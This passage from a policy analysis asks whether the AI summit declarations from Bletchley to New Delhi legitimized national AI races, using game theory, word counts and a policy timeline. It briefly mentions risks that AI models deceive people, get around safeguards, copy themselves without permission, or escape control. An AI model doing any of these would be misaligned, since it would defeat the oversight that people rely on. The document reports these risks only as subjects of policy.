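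The most direct evidence for this view would be a government making a concession after someone quoted a declaration it had endorsed. On the cover view, ministers would bring up the summits to end a discussion about limits, whereas on the channel view, their critics would bring them up to start one. In the House of Lords exchange of June 2026, the minister brought up the summits, and her critic pressed her on a different text, the Council of Europe's convention.

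## The view that declarations changed little either way

Ministers and their critics may both overrate the summits' influence. Governments had reasons to build advanced AI, or to be wary of it, before anyone drafted a declaration. On the sceptical view, they endorsed only what was consistent with those reasons, then carried on as before.

In their 2005 book *The Limits of International Law*, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued that states keep agreements when doing so suits them, when a stronger state forces them to, or when they fear retaliation for cheating, and that legal obligation itself has little influence. They were writing about binding law, and a voluntary declaration should influence states even less.

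### Agreements that ask for little

By the mid-1990s some scholars had noticed that states kept most of their treaties although violations were rarely punished, and concluded that punishment mattered little and governments could make more ambitious agreements without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answered with a story about a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She goes to concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She doesn't consider that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

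States seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may only mean that they promised what they were going to do anyway. Downs and his co-authors therefore ask how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can directly observe what states would have done, so they suggest estimating it from the situation when states signed, or from the trend in the years before.

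Much of Cold War arms control looks shallow on this measure. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those it had started. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Montreal Protocol fits the same pattern, since most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before countries ratified it.

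Deeper agreements have needed more enforcement. As trade rules grew stricter, governments made retaliation against violators almost automatic. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded sacrifices, and its parties cheated. Japan's battleship *Yamato* weighed nearly twice what the government had announced.

One awkward case for this argument is the START treaty, which cut nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without a treaty. That may be true, but it is also convenient, and it shows how much the argument depends on guessing what would have happened without the agreement.

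The AI declarations are about as shallow as an agreement can be. It is hard to name anything a government would have had to stop doing to comply with the Bletchley Declaration, so the lack of violations is not evidence of restraint. The risk thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul could have been a deeper commitment, but a sceptic would expect governments to let them lapse or to set them at a level that no company was about to reach.

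### What a promise can do in two simple games

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it binds no one and sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the idea that such messages never matter and the idea that they reliably lead to the best outcome. In their example, an employer can give a job applicant a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able even if she isn't, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

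The same reasoning applies to two states that must each choose between racing and restraint without knowing what the other will do. In the table, higher numbers are better for that state.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 3, other 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained themselves. A declaration doesn't alter these payoffs, so it doesn't change what either state does.

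The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains itself, the average payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. A state that puts *p* at 50 per cent races, because it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing. If a declaration persuaded it that *p* was 80 per cent, it would hold back, because it would expect 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing.

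*The Stag Hunt*, a book on the game of that name, points out that cooperation gets harder with more players. Suppose a state's restraint pays off only if two rivals also show restraint, and it estimates that each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that both do is 64 per cent, which is just too low to justify its own restraint.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is a stag hunt. Even the winner would risk a war, the loss of control over its own system and the end of its democracy, so each state would prefer that nobody raced. But a state could still race because it fears that a rival will. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence it built would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if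 the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If reassurance lowered its estimate for China to below 10 per cent, it would not.

A state needs less reassurance that others will hold back when a race looks worse. If mutual racing in the stag hunt above were worth 1 instead of 2, the threshold would fall from two-thirds to a half. A declaration might therefore help, even without a promise, by convincing governments that they all see the same danger. Bletchley's warning of catastrophe is the obvious candidate. A sceptic can answer that prominent researchers had given the same warning months earlier, and that ministers did not need a summit to read it.

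Katzke and Futerman have little confidence in declarations. They call a public statement a "relatively weak commitment device" because no embarrassment over a broken promise can outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They prefer inspections that show each side what the other is doing.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a more basic objection to promises in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In the stag hunt above, a state that plans to race gets 3 if its rival restrains itself but only 2 if its rival races too. It therefore wants its rival to restrain itself, and it will endorse a declaration of restraint as readily as a state that intends to comply. A signature, like Sally's claim when the demanding job pays more, is thus weak evidence of what the state will do.

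#### How people behave in these games

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested the objection on students in Barcelona. In each pair, one player could send the other a note stating their intended move. One version of the game had the same two-thirds threshold as the stag hunt above. Pairs reached the best outcome 84 per cent of the time with a note and 21 per cent without one. Most students told the truth in the stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma, where lying was to their advantage, 79 per cent of the notes promised cooperation and only about one sender in ten kept the promise.

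Two-way promises, which are closer to what happens at a summit, did worse in an experiment in Manchester. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had both players announce their intentions at the same time. In a game open to Aumann's objection, players who had exchanged promises to cooperate kept them less than half the time. Players kept such promises more than 96 per cent of the time in a nearly identical game, where a player who chose the safe move was unaffected by the other's choice. In the first game, communication raised the share of best outcomes from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent, but it also raised the share of mismatches, where only one player cooperated, from 27 to 47 per cent. Between states, a mismatch would leave one holding back while its rival raced.

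The Manchester game required more confidence than the example above, seven-eighths instead of two-thirds. But one of the Barcelona games required just as much and the notes still worked, so the level of risk alone can't explain the difference. The format may have mattered, since in Barcelona one person wrote a note by hand and in Manchester two people typed at the same time.

Charness also had some senders choose their move before writing the note. Their notes helped much less, and the results were not dramatically different from those of pairs who had no communication. A government that settles its AI budget before a summit is in a similar position, so it matters whether national race policies came before or after the declarations.

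Students playing strangers for about $10 are in a very different position from the American and Chinese governments, which deal with each other for decades and can watch what the other side builds. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, an experiment with several of these games, found that seeing a partner's previous move worked better than talk in games where talk should not be credible. Data centres and chip orders may therefore be better evidence of a rival's plans than the declarations its ministers endorse.

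The players in these experiments said they intended to cooperate, but no government at Bletchley promised to hold back. Even if nonbinding promises can sometimes produce restraint, the declarations contained no such promise.

### Governments that race in the open

A government that races openly does not need a summit declaration as cover. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's proclamation, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration called its 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", and *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes it as treating AI as a contest with a single victor.

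Defenders of the cover view can reply that the declarations produced this openness, and that governments still had to be more careful in 2023. The American record makes that hard to believe. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, fears of losing to China took hold in 2017, after Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. All this happened before Bletchley, which suggests that American leaders could already talk about a race with few consequences, and the declarations could hardly have made it much easier.

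A better reply is that other governments may still need political cover. Britain, Canada and South Korea are less able to ignore their allies, and a minister there who approves a large data centre may be glad to cite an international declaration on safety. Companies might also gain, since they need customers and permits, and taking part in an official process could reassure people more than slogans about victory would.

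But American companies that wanted to avoid regulation have also been able to cite rivalry with China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer found that OpenAI's submission on the action plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same sentiment in both American parties, that rules must not slow the country down in its race with China. If rivalry already works as an excuse, companies and politicians have less need to use a summit as one. This evidence is all American, though, and the reply about middle powers still needs to be checked against what their own ministers said.

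### Race talk as a cause in its own right

Some researchers think that talk of a race is itself pushing states to compete. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of the race narrative from those of an actual race. They wrote, five years before the first summit, that such language was already becoming more common, and warned that it could encourage developers to cut corners.

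In a later paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US–China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", according to the Transformer article, which one of his co-authors wrote. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, and that the real race to human-level AI is mostly among American companies.

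There is decent evidence for part of this view. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and never mentions artificial general intelligence. The government also has not concentrated the country's computing power, which a state project to build artificial general intelligence would probably require. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, but they warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

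Calling competition as a whole a "fiction" is still too strong. China's 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership in AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* adds that Beijing's internal deliberations are so opaque that outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules. A state can also want to lead in AI without trying to be the first to build a superintelligence.

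This research helps the sceptics because it offers a cause of racing that has nothing to do with the summits. But it also implies that words can change what states do, which is a problem for their view. In the stag hunt, even exaggerated talk of a race can start one, because it lowers each state's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back, and both race once that estimate falls below two-thirds.

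If threats to race can lower that estimate, promises of restraint should be able to raise it, but Aumann's objection makes them harder to believe. Threats are more credible because a state that plans to hold back has no reason to tell its rival that it will race, which would only provoke the rival into racing too. Even so, threats aren't perfectly credible, because politicians and companies may exaggerate a race to win votes or contracts at home.

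The researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the American action plan came out, with an opening line about a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but there is no equally clear record of a declaration having a comparable effect in the other direction.

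### What sceptics should expect to find

If the declarations changed little, the summits should not have altered the course of national AI policies. Spending and export controls should have changed in response to elections, technical breakthroughs and the actions of rivals. A sceptic would also expect the United States to have competed just as hard after endorsing the New Delhi declaration as after refusing to sign the Paris statement.

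If this view is right, the wording of the declarations should follow governments' priorities. When ministers become more interested in investment than in catastrophe, the declarations should reflect that soon afterwards, and states should endorse the new language as easily as the old. Institutions that the summits created should survive where a government has its own use for them. Companies should keep the promises that match what they already do. If governments start to call for strict controls on AI, they should be reacting to accidents or alarming new capabilities, and should mention Bletchley only in passing, if at all.

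Officials rarely record that a declaration made them hesitate, so evidence of the declarations' effects will be thin even if they did some good or harm. That gives the view that they changed little an unfair advantage, because the lack of evidence will look like support for it. But a single concession or abandoned bill that officials themselves attributed to a declaration would be strong evidence against this view.

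## How the wording changed from Bletchley to New Delhi

The three views imply different changes in the declarations' wording: stronger warnings, more precise promises, or text that simply follows governments' priorities. The warnings became more detailed at Seoul in May 2024, then almost disappeared from the Paris statement nine months later. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "risk".

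### Bletchley: a warning with room for national choice

In the best-known passage of the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, governments warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The harm could come from intentional misuse or from models not acting as humans intended. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they admitted that the models' capabilities were not fully understood.

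The next paragraph gets much less attention. In it, governments agreed that countries should consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, which could include classifying risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The agenda for future work repeats that last phrase. Its two items are a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies", which governments expected to differ from country to country.

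Read literally, these clauses did not license the pursuit of national advantage. "National circumstances" qualifies how a country classifies and manages risk, and "pro-innovation" describes a style of regulation. Neither phrase concerns a country's position relative to its rivals. A government that wanted stricter rules than its neighbours could also cite the same words.

However, the declaration sets no minimum standard either. A government might regulate lightly to attract AI companies from abroad, and other endorsers would struggle to find a clause that it had broken. The text therefore leaves room for governments to compete through lighter regulation, although it does not approve of their doing so.

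The Bletchley Declaration mentions investment only once, when it gives "the acceleration of investment in technology" as part of the reason why understanding AI's risks is urgent. This is the closest any of the four declarations comes to acknowledging a race.

### Seoul: safety becomes one goal of three

Six months later, the leaders at Seoul put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. In the text published by the UK government, the title of their declaration includes the phrase "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", and the second paragraph calls the three "inter-related goals". The leaders referred to "opportunities and challenges" and to a "broad range of risks" that they did not name, but they did not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophe.

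A short annex on safety science goes a little further, making safety partly a means to innovation. In it, the leaders affirmed that safety is "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", according to the copy posted by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how technology executives talk about AI, argues that Seoul "subtly foreshadowed the changing consensus" by adding innovation to the agenda. That is a fair account of how the goals were ranked, but the Bletchley governments had already asked for pro-innovation rules.

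The ministers' statement the next day complicates this account because it is more specific about danger than anything agreed at Bletchley. Six of its numbered paragraphs deal with safety, four with innovation and three with inclusivity. It describes two severe risks: that a model might meaningfully help "non-state actors" who want chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers also promised the work on risk thresholds that was meant to be ready before the Paris summit.

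The language is more national in the innovation paragraphs. Ministers wanted to foster "the development of AI industry ecosystems". They also recognized that a government's role is "not only to prioritize financial investment, R&D, and workforce development" but also to consider rules. That sentence recommends rules, but its wording presupposes that governments will put money into AI.

#### Where China stood

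China endorsed neither Seoul text, apparently for different reasons. The leaders' declaration came from ten countries and the EU, the same group that had met on the second day at Bletchley to discuss safety testing, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, the organizers kept that format for Seoul, with a ministers' day for all participants and a leaders' meeting for the smaller group. China's absence from the leaders' text therefore shows little about its view of the wording, although a commitment to promote "democratic values" would not have made it easier to join.

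The ministers' text is better evidence. China attended that session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of signatories, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China therefore never endorsed the most precise warning in the series, though it rejoined the signatories in Paris, where the text was less demanding.

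### Paris: the warning disappears

The Paris statement contains one sentence about risk, in which participants promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means false or manipulated content, and to continue work on transparency. The statement does not mention frontier AI, loss of control, biological weapons or the Seoul thresholds. Governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not repeat the warnings from those summits.

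The leaked draft of 30 January, published by Transformer, contains the identical sentence on information integrity and mentions no other risk. Whoever removed the warnings, or decided not to include them, had therefore done so at least eleven days before the summit opened, rather than in a last-minute bargain there.

Little else changed between the leak and the final text. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the final text fills in the number of participating countries as "over 100". On 7 February, the Council of the European Union circulated a sentence about a "mapping" of AI governance that is in neither the January draft nor the final statement. The drafters seem to have tried it and then gone back to their earlier wording. The French presidency's press copy also has a footnote naming nine founding members of the public interest AI platform.

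The statement's six priorities are access, trustworthiness, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. Safety still appears, but mainly as an adjective in lists such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The innovation priority is worded in more economic terms than anything else in the four declarations. It calls for "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". Without a comma after "concentration", this could mean that market concentration drives the recovery, but the intended driver is presumably innovation.

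Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits". The drafts support her criticism. The Paris statement mentions that earlier summits discussed safety but does not mention that governments had feared a catastrophe.

### New Delhi: seven pillars, with security third

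The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", and mentions at least one voluntary project under each, according to the copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

| Pillar, in the order of the text | Main projects mentioned |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy |
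| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons on AI adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |

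The New Delhi declaration uses weaker verbs than those from earlier summits. Under six of the pillars, the endorsers "take note" of a project, and under the security pillar they "recognize" that one is being developed. At Bletchley, governments "resolved" to cooperate on the risks, and at Seoul, ministers "planned" to identify thresholds.

Security comes third, and the endorsers justified it mainly by its benefits, calling secure and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They agreed that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important but did not describe any of those aspects. As remedies, they recognized "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They did not mention frontier AI or use the adjective "safe".

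Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety as the organizing idea towards adoption and development. Countries without frontier laboratories may consider this an improvement, since access to computing and training for workers matter more to them than a model they will never build. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). He wanted countries to build binding law on them. But the New Delhi declaration contains no risk, threshold or duty that a law could define more exactly, so the Seoul ministers' statement would be a better starting point for legislators.

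Language about risk returned in November 2026 in a separate text, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global".

### What a word count adds

The table shows how often seven words appear in each text, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets. The counts include plurals, headings and compounds such as "risk-based" and "pro-innovation". They exclude titles, lists of endorsers, the Seoul leaders' annex and related words such as "safe" and "innovative". Text lengths are approximate.

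| Text | Risk | Safety | Catastrophic | Innovation | Investment | Sovereignty | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley (1,135 words) | 18 (15.9) | 12 (10.6) | 1 (0.9) | 2 (1.8) | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul, leaders (680 words) | 4 (5.9) | 8 (11.8) | 0 | 3 (4.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul, ministers (1,775 words) | 22 (12.4) | 21 (11.8) | 0 | 8 (4.5) | 1 (0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Paris (800 words) | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 | 3 (3.8) | 1 (1.3) | 0 | 0 |
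| New Delhi (915 words) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (4.4) | 0 | 1 (1.1) | 0 |

"Innovation" more than doubled in frequency between Bletchley and Seoul and has stayed at about the same level since. The large change after Seoul was the loss of "risk" and then of "safety". Access, energy, jobs and skills replaced much of that language. The table therefore supports only half of the common description of the series as moving from safety to innovation.

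The word "competition" appears in none of the declarations, and "sovereignty" appears once. Investment was a major theme of the speeches in Paris and New Delhi, but the declarations hardly mention it. The summits' announcements give a very different picture from the declarations.

Word counts have limits. The numbers are so small that one extra sentence in the Paris statement could have doubled its count for "risk". The same word can also be used in different ways. One of the 21 uses of "safety" in the ministers' statement refers to "social safety nets", and one of the four in the Paris statement is part of the name of the Bletchley summit. Governments at Bletchley gave investment as a reason for urgency, whereas those in Paris wanted to encourage investment in sustainable AI systems. A text could also promote national rivalry at length without using the word "competition".

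A count also can't explain why the wording changed. Each host led the drafting, so the texts may reflect the hosts' priorities more than those of the other endorsers. The countries that joined later may also have cared less about frontier AI, but that can't explain much of the change, because nearly all the original endorsers stayed. Of the 28 countries that originally endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list for New Delhi. Those 26 governments endorsed a warning of catastrophe in 2023 and, just over two years later, a text that does not mention risk.

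### Two refusals in Paris, and two endorsements in New Delhi

The United States and Britain both refused to endorse the Paris statement, but the reasons they gave pointed in different directions.

Britain objected that the text did too little. A government spokesperson said on the day that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Downing Street added that the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), and denied that it was following the United States. In a written answer in Hansard in March, the technology minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that Britain had "worked hard" to get acceptable wording and had failed. She also said that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris,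 on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on work. Twycross's letter in July repeated the spokesperson's two objections almost exactly.

In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the British government disagreed with. The government's objection was at least coherent, since a text can be unacceptable because of what it omits. A spokesperson for the prime minister also said, more bluntly, that Britain would only sign up to initiatives "in the UK's national interest", Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters.

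The United States did not explain its refusal at first, according to the same report. It reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The American delegation also warned that regulation could hold back innovation. Vice President JD Vance used his Paris speech to shift attention "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios (2026) put it in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*.

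A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration came out the next day with the United States among the endorsers, the Oman Observer reported. India had delayed the release by a day to collect more endorsements, evidently without changing the text, which still matched the Council of the European Union's draft of 10 February.

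The American change of position is easy to explain from the wording. The Paris statement refers repeatedly to inclusive AI and AI governance, and it mentions diversity and gender equality. None of those terms is in the New Delhi declaration. It still covers the environment, but only through a concern for energy-efficient systems and AI's demands on natural resources. MeriTalk judges that the passage on industry-led voluntary measures and innovation matches the Trump administration's position. Brookings takes the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. It is unclear whether India chose the wording to win over the Americans, because its government wanted investment and so had its own reasons to prefer it.

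Britain's change of position is harder to explain. In Paris, it had wanted more clarity on global governance and harder questions about national security. The New Delhi declaration does not discuss governance, and on security it has a sentence about the importance of security in AI systems. By the standard it applied in Paris, Britain should have refused again. The public record does not settle why it didn't. Its priorities may have changed, it may never have cared about its objections as much as it said, or it may have found a weak text easier to endorse when the United States was doing so too.

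China endorsed both the Paris and New Delhi texts, but a country can endorse a text with very little involvement. TIME reported that China was "all but absent" from the New Delhi summit, which took place in the week of Chinese New Year.

### Why the endorser counts differ

Most of the conflicting totals come from counting different things. Including the EU raises the total from 28 to 29 for Bletchley and from 10 to 11 for Seoul.

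The French presidency's press copy of the Paris statement lists 73 signatories. Fifteen are organizations, including the UN, several research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. The other 58 entries include Estonia twice, so they represent 57 countries. Canada's copy removes the duplicate and adds Cambodia, bringing the number of countries to 58.

Bhavsar reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that 88 countries had adopted the New Delhi declaration. India's technology minister counted 86 countries and two international organizations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh, one of three countries that IANS reported had joined late. Adding the other two, Costa Rica and Guatemala, brings the total to 91, made up of 89 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development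 (a UN agency).

### Military AI is outside the texts

A footnote in the French presidency's press copy limits the Paris statement to civil uses, supposedly like the texts of earlier summits. The copy on the Canadian prime minister's website does not include the footnote, so its readers would not know about the limit.

The earlier declarations do not state the exclusion so clearly. The Bletchley declaration does not mention military uses. At Seoul, ministers recognized their role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. A model that a defence ministry builds for itself is neither, so the effect is similar to an explicit exclusion. The New Delhi declaration does not exclude military uses or mention armed forces.

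At Seoul, ministers warned that AI might help terrorists or other private groups with weapons. They reminded states to respect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons but did not discuss how states might use AI in their own armies. The Paris statement lists humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, among many subjects for "global reflection". This is an odd inclusion in a text about civil uses, and the statement does not discuss it further.

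A government could comply with all four declarations and still develop military AI as fast as it was able to. This matters for judging national competition because military strength is one of the main reasons states give for wanting to lead. The boundary between civilian and military uses is also hard to draw in practice, since the same frontier model can summarize medical records or help plan an attack. Governments agreed to discuss only non-military uses, but they are competing partly over who has the best model for any use.

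### Do the texts treat national advantage as a legitimate aim?

A declaration passes the first test of normalization only if governments use it to approve of a state getting or staying ahead. A few phrases come close, but none expresses approval of one country's lead over another. Ministers at Seoul wanted AI industry ecosystems. In the Paris statement, governments looked forward to industrial recovery and insisted that countries own their "transition strategies". The New Delhi endorsers promised to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". One country can build an industry or keep control of its own policy without preventing others from doing the same.

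Other clauses point the opposite way. The Bletchley governments wanted to help developing countries build AI capacity, the Paris signatories opposed market concentration, and the New Delhi endorsers wanted to enable "all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". Governments use the language of leadership in documents they write alone. In the Twycross letter, for instance, the British government calls Britain "one of the world's leaders in AI security" and hopes to cement that position.

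Governments did not endorse racing in the declarations, which therefore fail the first test. This is only modest evidence of what governments believed, because dozens of countries with no prospect of leading had to accept each text, and they were unlikely to endorse another country's lead. Supporters of the normalization claim can reply that silence helped normalize racing, since governments stopped warning about frontier AI after Seoul and never criticized racing. That silence might have made racing more respectable, but the evidence would have to come from how governments defended their policies or what consequences they faced for racing.

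## Whether national race policies came before or after the declarations

The United States and China had both set out to lead in AI before any government endorsed a summit declaration. The declarations can't have caused those early policies, but they could have made later ones easier to adopt or defend. The table lists the main national measures and the four summits in chronological order. It also includes two model releases that might explain some of the measures: ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

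| Date | Country or event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China | National plan sets a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 |
| 7 October 2022 | United States | First broad controls on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| 30 November 2022 | Model release | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Britain | Budget promises about £900 million for a supercomputer and AI research computing |
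| 17 October 2023 | United States | Government tightens the chip controls |
| 30 October 2023 | United States | Executive order on AI safety, with measures to attract foreign experts |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | Britain raises its budget for AI research computing from £100 million to £300 million |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit | Leaders and ministers endorse separate texts |
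| August 2024 | Britain | New government shelves £1.3 billion of computing projects |
| 24 October 2024 | United States | National security memorandum calls for American leadership in safe AI |
| 13 January 2025 | Britain | AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 13 January 2025 | United States | Framework sorts countries into tiers for access to AI chips |
| 20 January 2025 | Model release | DeepSeek releases R1 |
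| 21 January 2025 | United States | President Trump announces Stargate, a private data-centre venture of up to $500 billion |
| 23 January 2025 | United States | Executive order on American leadership in AI |
| 9 February 2025 | France | President Macron announces €109 billion of private investment |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit | European Commission announces InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion |
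| 23 July 2025 | United States | Action plan, "Winning the Race" |
| 26 July 2025 | China | Action plan for global AI governance |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | India forecasts over $200 billion of investment and joins a US-led technology alliance |
| 12 June 2026 | United States | Directive bars foreigners from two of Anthropic's models |

Much of the money in the table is private. Stargate, the French package and most of the Indian total are company plans that a government announced or welcomed. They show what leaders wanted credit for. Export controls are stronger evidence of racing, because a government has to write and enforce them, and they often hurt its own companies.

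### Policies in place before Bletchley

Before the summits began, American officials were already open about wanting a technological lead. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. This is further evidence that national AI competition was already largely normal in Washington.

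The Biden administration tightened the chip controls fifteen days before Bletchley, then endorsed the same declaration as China. Although this looks like the mix of cooperative talk and competitive action that the cover view predicts, the administration did not need the declaration to get the controls through, because they came first and it defended them on national security grounds.

The US executive order of 30 October 2023 addressed both safety and competition. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, a firmer demand than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It also directed officials to make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas, and presented American leadership in AI as a goal. The United States had endorsed the declaration's warning of catastrophe, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, including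 the reporting requirement, the rule that came closest to acting on that warning.

British spending depended more on budgets and elections than on summits. The Conservative government promised about £900 million for computing before it announced that it would host a summit. After Labour won the 2024 election, it shelved £1.3 billion of projects, saying that its predecessor had not set aside the money. Five months later, Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan proposed expanding public computing capacity for AI at least twentyfold by 2030. If the Bletchley Declaration had made such spending easier to defend, the effect was too weak to prevent cuts when the budget was tight.

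Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote that plan, had also represented the prime minister in preparing the Bletchley summit. One adviser worked on both the talk and the action, which Brunsson's account assigns to separate departments. This suggests that some people in government saw safety diplomacy and national growth as parts of the same policy. They could have sincerely held that view, and would have had no need to conceal either aim from people working on the other.

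### The month before Paris

Six of the measures in the table came within thirty days, between 13 January and 11 February 2025. The change of American president explains some of this timing. Biden's officials issued the chip framework in their last week in office, and the Trump administration replaced Biden's approach to AI a few days later, in its first week. It later repealed the framework, which had put partners such as India in what Kratsios called "a supposed second tier".

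Shortly before hosting a cooperative summit, Macron called the French package "exactly the equivalent" for France of Stargate, in the same ratio, according to TechCrunch's *Macron unveils $112B AI investment package, France’s answer to US’ Stargate*, which noted that France has about a fifth of the American population. He was responding to an American announcement, and his comparison did not depend on a declaration.

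At the Paris summit, Vance said that the United States was the leader in AI and that the Trump administration planned to keep it that way (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said the most powerful systems would be built in America with American chips, and told the other governments, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

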